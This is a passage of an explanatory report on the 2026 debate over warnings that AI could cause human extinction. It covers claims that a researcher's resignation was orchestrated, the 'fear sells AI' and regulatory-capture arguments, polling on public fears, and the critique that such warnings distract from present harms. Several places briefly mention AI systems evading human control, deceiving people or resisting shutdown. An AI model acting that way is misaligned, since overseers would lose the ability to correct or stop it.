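The best evidence of planning is the briefing to the Journal, which could not have quoted Coxon on his resignation unless he or somebody helping him had spoken to it first. But people with an announcement often brief a reporter who agrees to hold the story until a set time. Coxon asked roughly ten people to share the thread, which shows that he wanted publicity but does not show that the safety groups had organised it.

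Sacks's supporters have tried to document the funding. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* reports that a fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, but acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Grants like these help explain why professional advocates were ready to react on a Tuesday evening, but they don't show that anyone told them to. Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over similar fears, would have had reason to share the thread whoever funded him.

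Coxon told the Journal, in the article republished by the Hindustan Times, that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He added that a response like this "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture". His reply does not fully answer the allegation, since a person can decide alone to resign and still get plenty of help publicising it.

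Later in September, Pirate Wires, a news site that covers Silicon Valley, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon as his thread spread. The site cited two unnamed people and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. On the same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all."

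RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats this as a flat contradiction. Coxon made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. The email is consistent with that claim because it dates from the day after the thread, when any newly famous person might want help with interview requests. But if the firm was already working with him when he spoke to Baier, his answer on Fox was misleading.

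A more serious detail in RedState's account, which has received less emphasis, is that the firm reportedly booked interviews for Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is correct, somebody at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. Yudkowsky is one of the firm's clients, but Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of extinction warnings, is also a client, so the firm is unlikely to be promoting a single cause.

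Even a well-planned launch would explain only the start of the thread's spread. Friends and publicists can add to a post's early views, but they have much less influence over its later spread, which depends on strangers and X's ranking system. Kokotajlo's 50,000 followers equal about 0.03 per cent of the thread's eventual 170 million views.

Organised efforts to draw attention to AI risk also fail regularly. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees made little impression. Daniel Roher, an Oscar-winning director, told the Journal that he had expected his documentary about AI risk, released in March, to have a bigger impact. Coxon was probably right that nobody could have guaranteed a response on this scale, but someone may still have tried to get one.

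Sacks also objected to calling Coxon a whistleblower, because Coxon had disclosed no data or documents. This objection is stronger. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." He was reporting what his colleagues believed and predicting where competition would lead, not leaking evidence of hidden wrongdoing. Evan Hubinger's public agreement did give some support to his account of what colleagues believed.

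### Does fear sell AI?

Brian Merchant made the marketing argument in the Los Angeles Times on 31 March 2023, within days of the pause letter becoming news. His column was headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". A machine that might end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning about it can also advertise it. Customers may want such a machine, or fear that their competitors will get it first.

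The argument returned with the Statement on AI Risk and again with Coxon's thread. Coxon claimed that his warning was no marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, responded in an October 2026 commentary for Fortune, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He wrote that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public, and their investors needed to believe the technology was worth enormous sums.

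Merchant's headline was about what companies want, whereas Serazio says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Evidence that Coxon or Hubinger is sincere therefore does not count against his claim. But his claim depends on fear attracting money, and there is little evidence that it does.

Some evidence suggests that the warnings are bad for business. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. When companies choose their own message to the public, they evidently prefer to present AI as helpful in everyday life, not as a threat to humanity. After Coxon's thread, Erez Kaminski, whose company sells software to makers of medical devices, told the Journal that about half his customers had raised anxieties about AI in calls that week. Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view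 of AI. The industry's allies would have little reason to complain about the warnings, or to pay influencers to praise AI, if they thought fear was good for sales.

Investors may respond differently from consumers. They could read a warning as a sign that AI will replace much paid work, and so value AI companies more highly. A researcher could check whether AI share prices change just after prominent warnings, although OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Coxon posted.

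Coxon's finances are evidence against the marketing theory, but weaker evidence than he first suggested. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But when a Stanford professor later asked why he kept his OpenAI shares, he said, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He would gain from a rise in OpenAI's value, but would presumably lose money under the ban on improving models that he had raised as a possibility.

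Campaigners can gain from fear more directly. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems evade human control, usually relies on grants. In the days after the thread, it received several individual donations, including one of $40,000.

### Do companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Established companies can gain even from strict rules, because the cost of complying falls more heavily on small competitors. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $20 million a year for safety audits. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audits, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it.

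Sam Altman gave critics some reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A post on the personal website fromjason.xyz accuses company heads of using the Statement on AI Risk to lobby Congress for "self-serving regulations". Industry-backed super PACs similarly accuse AI safety groups of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

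The best test of the charge is who would bear the burden of a proposed rule. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would support the critics. SB 53, the California law that Encode AI campaigned for, gives them weaker support, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Leading the Future's spending also counts against the theory that the industry as a whole wants regulation, because its backers are paying to keep restrictions to a minimum.

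Companies could also benefit from agreeing to slow down together, because they could save money without losing customers to one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to coordinate their pace, while noting that this might break antitrust law without a government waiver. CAIS's newsletter reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. But someone who sincerely feared a race would also propose an agreement to slow down.

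### The replies to the charge of self-interest

Many of the people who signed the warnings were professors, not company staff, and Geoffrey Hinton had left his job at Google. Professors may still own shares or earn consulting fees, so they were not necessarily disinterested. But a company's marketing plan is a poor explanation for why people who don't work there would sign, especially those who gave up a job.

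LessWrong users were also discussing the argument years before OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Reporter.gr's *AI*, a Greek summary of a Washington Post article, describes two warnings by Hubinger. In 2022, when he worked for a little-known non-profit group, he said in a talk that an AI that believed it could kill us would simply do so. Few people noticed. In September 2026 he expressed a similar fear as a team leader at a company preparing to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion, and his post drew tens of millions of views.

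Hubinger evidently did not invent his fear to sell Anthropic's products. But the Post reports that people connected with the AI safety movement founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. A sincere belief can become commercially useful later, so we can't infer from the argument's early date how companies use it now. Kokotajlo denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he told the Post there was "a real risk" of many advocates being "too cozy with AI companies".

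In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction. Most of the people who discuss it in a set of interviews published by Palisade Research are former employees, and he argues that a company using fear as marketing would not silence its most frightened staff. This counts against a simple publicity scheme, but less against the idea that executives want to control the message themselves, as they do on most subjects.

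Companies have also paused work or delayed releases over safety concerns, which costs them money. A delay is better evidence of sincerity than an interview, especially when a rival could use the time to catch up, but it can also be good publicity. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for almost nine months because of possible misuse. The decision made GPT-2 famous, although it was only a modest text generator.

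### Why a motive does not settle whether the warning is true

A roofer who says a roof is about to collapse may want the work, but that doesn't affect the state of the roof. His motive gives the homeowner good reason to get a second opinion, but not to conclude that the roof is sound.

An insider's warning can be evidence of danger even to someone who suspects the insider's motives. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as the warnings claim, which is odds of 1 to 19. She believes an insider would speak out with a probability of 60 per cent if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it were not. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds should rise to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent.

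Now suppose she learns that the insider would profit from warning people and had a 60 per cent chance of doing so either way. The warning no longer helps her distinguish the two cases, so her estimate should go back to 5 per cent. It should not fall further, because the profit motive is not evidence of safety.

The calculation applies only to testimony, where she has to rely on the speaker's honesty or judgement. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is mostly testimony, because outsiders can't inspect how he reached it. Carlsmith's six premises are an argument, and a reader can examine them without knowing who paid for his time. People who deny the danger can have motives too. Yann LeCun and the backers of Leading the Future have careers or investments in AI, but we can learn as little from their interests as from those of the people giving warnings about whether an advanced system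 would resist being switched off.

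## Did the exposure change what people believe?

People rate the danger of human extinction from AI higher just after reading or watching a news item about it than they did before. It is harder to show that years of such coverage changed what a whole population believes. In Britain, the share of people who named AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction more than doubled between February 2022 and June 2023. In the United States, concern that AI would end the human race fell after the warnings of spring 2023 and was rising again by mid-2025. Between 2023 and September 2026, this concern became much more common among liberals but no more common among conservatives.

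### What one news item does

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to make the danger better known, tested seven news items in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, a survey-recruitment website, and gave each item to a different group of 50. One group read Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide halt. Another read a Fox News article about Hinton's remark that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable".

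Participants answered the same three questions before and after their item. They ranked three events they believed could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the likelihood of extinction from AI as a percentage, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Participants who gave AI more prominence as a cause of extinction | Average rise in estimated likelihood | Average rise in concern |
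|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
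| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

Every item raised the averages, and a rise of 11 percentage points is large for a single article. The figures for prominence are the weakest evidence, because someone who has just watched a programme about dangerous AI will have AI in mind when she next lists dangers, even if her beliefs have not changed. Still, about half the participants did not give AI more prominence, even in the groups with the largest increases.

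The Observatory describes no control group, which would have answered the questions twice without seeing anything about AI. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the news items and how much from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. The Observatory also did not question people again weeks later, and it acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

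The groups were also too small to compare the items reliably. In groups of 50, CNN's 48 per cent is 24 people and Fox News's 30 per cent is 15, a difference of nine people, which is close to what chance could produce. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, because more than 80 per cent of participants trusted CNN, CNBC, TIME and The Economist to some degree, against 55 and 62 per cent in the two Fox groups. That may be right, but the items also differed in speaker, argument and length, and the Fox video raised the average estimate about as much as The Economist did.

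Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, an advocacy group, co-wrote one of the TIME articles it tested. This is a conflict of interest, though his article ranked near the bottom on estimated likelihood.

The direction of the effect is probably correct. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran much larger randomised experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, and they also found that reading about AI catastrophe raised concern about it.

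### Why 53, 63 and 73 per cent are not a trend

Three widely reported American polls appear to show fear rising ten points from one poll to the next. In October 2025, 53 per cent of respondents to a YouGov (2025) poll for Yahoo thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Public First's poll for Politico, in the week after Coxon's thread, gave 63 per cent, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave 73 per cent.

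| Poll | Dates and sample | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 adults; margin of error 3.1 points | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults; 2.2 points | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
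| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 adults; 3.5 points | How concerned they are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

(Quinnipiac's field dates come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a Lebanese site's version of agency reports.)

The pollsters asked different questions, about likelihood, risk and concern, so the headline figures could rise from poll to poll without anyone changing their mind. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity would tell YouGov that this is unlikely, so she would not be among the 53 per cent. She would probably tell Public First that it is a significant risk, which would put her among the 63 per cent, and she would tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned.

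Quinnipiac's wording is also the easiest to accept, because people can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without thinking it likely to end it. The figure isn't new, either. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that August that about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. YouGov had questioned 1,001 people in July for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Quinnipiac's own May 2023 question can't serve as a baseline because it asked whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54 per cent said it would threaten humanity and 31 per cent said it would help.

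Even two questions about likelihood can get very different answers. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. If all these polls were treated as one series, belief would appear to have halved between October and June and then more than doubled by mid-September.

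Adding a condition to a survey question also changes the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". A person can agree with that and still be confident that the safeguards will be adequate. "Significant harm" also falls well short of extinction.

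Finally, none of these figures measures how many people accept the campaigners' argument. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose AI agents. So many of those who fear for human survival probably have misuse in mind rather than loss of control. The Future of Life Institute also tested knowledge. Just under half of its respondents could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could accurately assess its ability to prevent a shutdown, which is the subject of Carlsmith's fourth step.

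### Agreement bias

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. Respondents may agree because they are polite, in a hurry, or unsure and tend to assume the statement has some basis.

A pollster can estimate the bias towards agreement by putting a statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half. Suppose that 40 per cent of people think AI will destroy humanity and 60 per cent think it will not, but that one in five on each side agrees with whichever statement they are given. If the statement is that AI will destroy humanity, the 40 per cent agree, and so do a fifth of the other 60, which makes 52 per cent. If the statement is that humanity will survive AI, the 60 per cent agree, and so do a fifth of the other 40, which makes 68 per cent. The two results add up to 120 per cent, and the 20 points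 above 100 equal the share of people who agree with either statement when given it.

The Yahoo poll contains a hint of this bias. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Since 53 and 61 add up to 114, at least 14 per cent of respondents must have called both outcomes likely, although the usual argument for extinction involves machines that surpass people. Someone could still believe both, for example by expecting an AI no smarter than people to start a nuclear war, so the overlap suggests the bias but doesn't show how large it is.

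Naming a danger also seems to raise concern about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about the human race ending, before mentioning any cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Taken literally, these results are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried about humanity ending. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests how much worry a question can produce even with little news coverage.

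On the same list, 46 per cent were concerned about AI, well above the figure for aliens, so most of that concern can't be dismissed in this way. YouGov had also found 46 per cent a week earlier, in a poll that mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks" before asking about extinction. For the second poll, it moved the pause question to the end, asked about AI alongside other dangers and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. One in ten chose that answer, but the share who were concerned stayed the same. Reordering the questions made much less difference than changing whether they ask about likelihood, risk or concern.

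### What happens when pollsters repeat a question

Measuring a change in opinion requires surveys that keep the same wording, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The clearest series to span ChatGPT's release comes from Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports the share of Britons who picked "robots/artificial intelligence" when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. That share was 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in June 2023, shortly after the Statement on AI Risk. AI was the only cause whose share rose in the 15 months between the last two surveys.

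Britons had changed their minds about what might end humanity, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. However, support for government contingency plans against AI and robots rose by 20 points in a year, to 64 per cent, the same level as support for plans against volcanic eruptions and tsunamis.

The Existential Risk Observatory's experiments show a similar pattern. Before seeing any news item, 6.9 per cent of participants in December 2022 and 12.3 per cent in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction. That is an increase of 78 per cent, not the 178 per cent the Observatory reports. At least four in five participants in every April group knew of ChatGPT, and the Observatory thinks coverage of the chatbot may explain the increase. Neither this result nor the British one can separate the effect of the warnings from the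 effect of ChatGPT itself.

Americans' concern about AI in general also rose sharply in the same period. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to its *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The figure has barely moved since, and was 52 per cent again in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). But the question doesn't distinguish concern about extinction from other concerns, such as cheating in schools.

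The best American series on concern about extinction itself began only after the pause letter. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 20,810 adults rated their concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov repeated the question that November, after the Bletchley summit, the total was 43 per cent. By the start of December 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*.

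A ten-point drop is too big to blame on sampling. The alarm of spring 2023 may have worn off, as one would expect if news items have mainly short-term effects. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that people got used to chatbots. Attitudes to AI in general softened at roughly the same time. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

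Concern about extinction started to recover before any of the events of 2026. YouGov (2025) reports that it rose from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June, although the change is only just larger than chance would produce with samples of this size. From December 2024 to June 2025, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 to 47 per cent. People apparently grew more negative about AI in general, and their fear of extinction rose as part of that.

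### Did September 2026 change minds?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. That was the highest share since Reuters began asking the question in March, but a three-point change between polls of this size could easily be due to chance.

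Quinnipiac University found no increase on a similar question. In late September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share had already risen from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March, well before Coxon posted.

Both questions concern AI in general, and people could easily become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life. Politico and Quinnipiac asked about extinction or human survival in September 2026, but neither had asked the same question in August. YouGov reused its question about the end of the human race, but compared the answers with those from 2023. Those three years also included the attack on Hugging Face and a great deal of ordinary experience with chatbots, so the comparison cannot show whether fear of extinction jumped in the week of Coxon's thread.

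The warnings had some credibility with the public. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, and 26 per cent thought such statements were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The executives' general reputation would suggest a worse result, since 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

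### Party and country

In 2023 YouGov found that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 concern had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. If the warnings alone had driven the change, concern would probably have risen at least somewhat among conservatives too, since they could watch Coxon on Fox News. Donald Trump's dismissal of the danger may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents, but the polls cannot establish this.

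The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. According to The Blaze's breakdown of the answers, 17 per cent of each group thought destruction almost certain, and most of the difference came from people who called the risk significant.

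The gap is wider when pollsters ask about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called those risks very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views of AI do not closely follow party or age, based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults the same week.

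Comparisons between countries are harder because pollsters asked different questions. In 2023, 17 per cent of Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction, while 46 per cent of Americans said they were concerned about it. These figures don't show that Britons were less worried, because Britons could choose only three causes, while Americans could say they were concerned about all nine on their list, as a tenth of them did. The rankings are easier to compare, and people in both countries put AI behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

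### Support for a pause

Most Americans like the idea of slowing AI down, but the level of support again depends on what pollsters propose. In early April 2023, YouGov described the pause letter to respondents and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69 per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it, compared with 48 and 31 per cent in the Politico poll of September 2026.

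The 2023 and 2026 questions described different pauses, so comparing their results doesn't show that support collapsed. The 2023 pause would have lasted six months and covered only some kinds of development. The 2026 pause had no time limit, and respondents chose between two arguments, that AI is already "good enough" and that more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. A person who wants both safety and benefits could support the first pause and reject the second.

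YouGov tested the effect of wording in its second poll of April 2023 by giving each respondent one of three versions at random. Support for a six-month pause was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it described the letter, and 60 per cent when it also gave the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, these differences could be due to chance. Support under the wording that described the letter had also fallen eight points from the first poll, which found 69 per cent about a week earlier. The first poll came just after the letter, and its respondents had already answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, so either the news or the order of the questions may have mattered more than the description of the letter.

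People often choose a middle option when a poll offers one. When Quinnipiac offered four choices in September 2026, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. Many people already wanted a slowdown long before Coxon resigned. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, 72 per cent wanted slower development and 8 per cent wanted it faster.

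### Why people can believe the warning and rank it low

In The Argument's June 2026 poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely but did not choose AI, and only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and chose it. Roughly two-thirds of those who prioritised AI evidently had some other reason, such as jobs.

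The format of the questions is part of the explanation. A person can agree that AI is dangerous and also agree that inflation, crime and nuclear war are dangerous, but if asked to list her top two issues, she has to leave nearly everything out.

Respondents can also give an alarming answer without treating it as a prediction about their own lives. In April 2023, 18 per cent of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, but probably few of them gave up long-term plans such as saving for retirement. In Britain that year, YouGov asked people what first came to mind about AI. Only 17 per cent thought of an apocalypse, while 52 per cent thought of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society.

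Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He points out that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries but support them in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. He compares the situation to abortion before 2022. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it.

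## Why did critics call the warnings a distraction from present harms?

Many critics of the extinction warnings hold the distraction hypothesis, the view that the warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. They object to this as much as to the prediction itself. Researchers can test part of this complaint by counting laws or grants, but counting can't settle the parts that depend on how likely the catastrophe is or who should be responsible for what AI does.

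### A complaint older than ChatGPT

Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in the journal Nature, six years before ChatGPT, that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Kate Crawford studies the social effects of AI and Ryan Calo is a law professor, and both had just helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI.

Crawford and Calo gave examples of errors by existing software rather than dangers from superintelligence. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who joked that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". American judges, for example, were using software to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Another program, designed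 to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia, advised doctors to send people with asthma home despite their high risk. It had learned from records of people who needed further care, in which asthma patients rarely appeared because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care.

Crawford and Calo also wrote that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate about AI's social effects, but they gave no figures. In a small sample of tweets that Krafft and colleagues collected three years later, extinction came up about as often as discrimination. Crawford and Calo were milder than many later critics. They called thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and they asked for more research on deployed systems without asking people to stop discussing future ones.

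*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports similar views among 25 scholars interviewed in the summer of 2020. The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from critical voices. One said that the wonderful stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make a takeover easy to talk about, but that the easiest risk to describe isn't necessarily the greatest. Chubb and colleagues concluded that stories of existential risk, "while important", may distract from pressing issues. The interviews recorded experts' opinions and did not measure the stories' effect, but they show that the complaint predated the publicity of 2023.

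### The critics of 2023

In 2023, critics made this complaint about almost every prominent warning. On 31 March, two days after newspapers reported the pause letter, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors published a reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, and named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was a little unfair, since the letter's signatories had asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, and the critics themselves endorsed the letter's proposal to watermark synthetic media. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

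After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that Hinton's warnings distracted from more pressing threats. In June she called the extinction story a "ghost story" that was taking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, said the same month that science fiction was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October that prioritising hypothetical harms over existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

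Nature, which had published Crawford and Calo, made a similar argument in its own editorial at the end of June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors objected that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

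### What critics mean by distraction

The simplest version of the complaint is that attention is finite. The fullest account of how this might work is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to think about, so one subject can occupy nearly everybody at once. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) adds an objection about limited worry rather than limited attention, which is that misinformation and loss of privacy look trifling beside the annihilation of humanity.

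Because people's attention is limited, time spent reading about extinction takes time away from something else, but not necessarily from reading about present harms. Someone who reads about extinction for an hour might otherwise have read about facial recognition or football.

Richards and colleagues worry that making AI extinction a global priority would divert effort from AI's present harms and also from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. The Statement on AI Risk had invited comparison with other global threats by placing extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a commentary published the day after the statement, similarly argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. At the time, the world was still in a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made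 nuclear war an imminent threat. Evidence that AI ethics groups are thriving would not answer this objection, because climate campaigners could still be losing out.

Other critics are concerned with what lawmakers do. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in a newsletter, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), that regulators who work on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself have less time for privacy, transparency or antitrust. He noted that laws on those subjects would be less convenient for technology companies. Richards and colleagues go further and argue that rules designed for hypothetical machines could do damage now. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the danger is a system that escapes human control, but it could also make models less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. This is the most concrete form of the complaint, because it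 identifies a policy on which preventing extinction conflicts with reducing present harms. It doesn't apply to every rule, though. Richards and colleagues accept that everybody can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

In the DAIR reply, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" treats the software as the one acting and obscures the company that made it. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, somebody chose its training data, somebody sold the program and somebody bought it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Amba Kak, director of the AI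 Now Institute, made a related point to Nature, saying that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

This argument applies however much attention present harms receive, because a newspaper could double its coverage of them and still describe each one as something "the AI" did. But a warning about extinction does not have to hide who is responsible. Jacob Coxon's thread accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives, and the pause letter demanded that companies stop what they were doing.

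Finally, many critics think the extinction claim is too weak to belong in the debate. In *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, Meyer (2023) reported hearing Whittaker tell a Berlin audience that there was no evidence of AI being "on the brink of malevolent superintelligence". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that people who fear extinction rely on "junk science" from company laboratories. One of their examples was a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another was OpenAI's claim that its systems can solve problems absent from their training data. Outsiders could not check this claim because OpenAI kept the data secret.

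Secrecy is a good reason to distrust a company's claims about its product. It is a weaker reason to doubt the case for extinction risk, which concerns systems that companies might build later.

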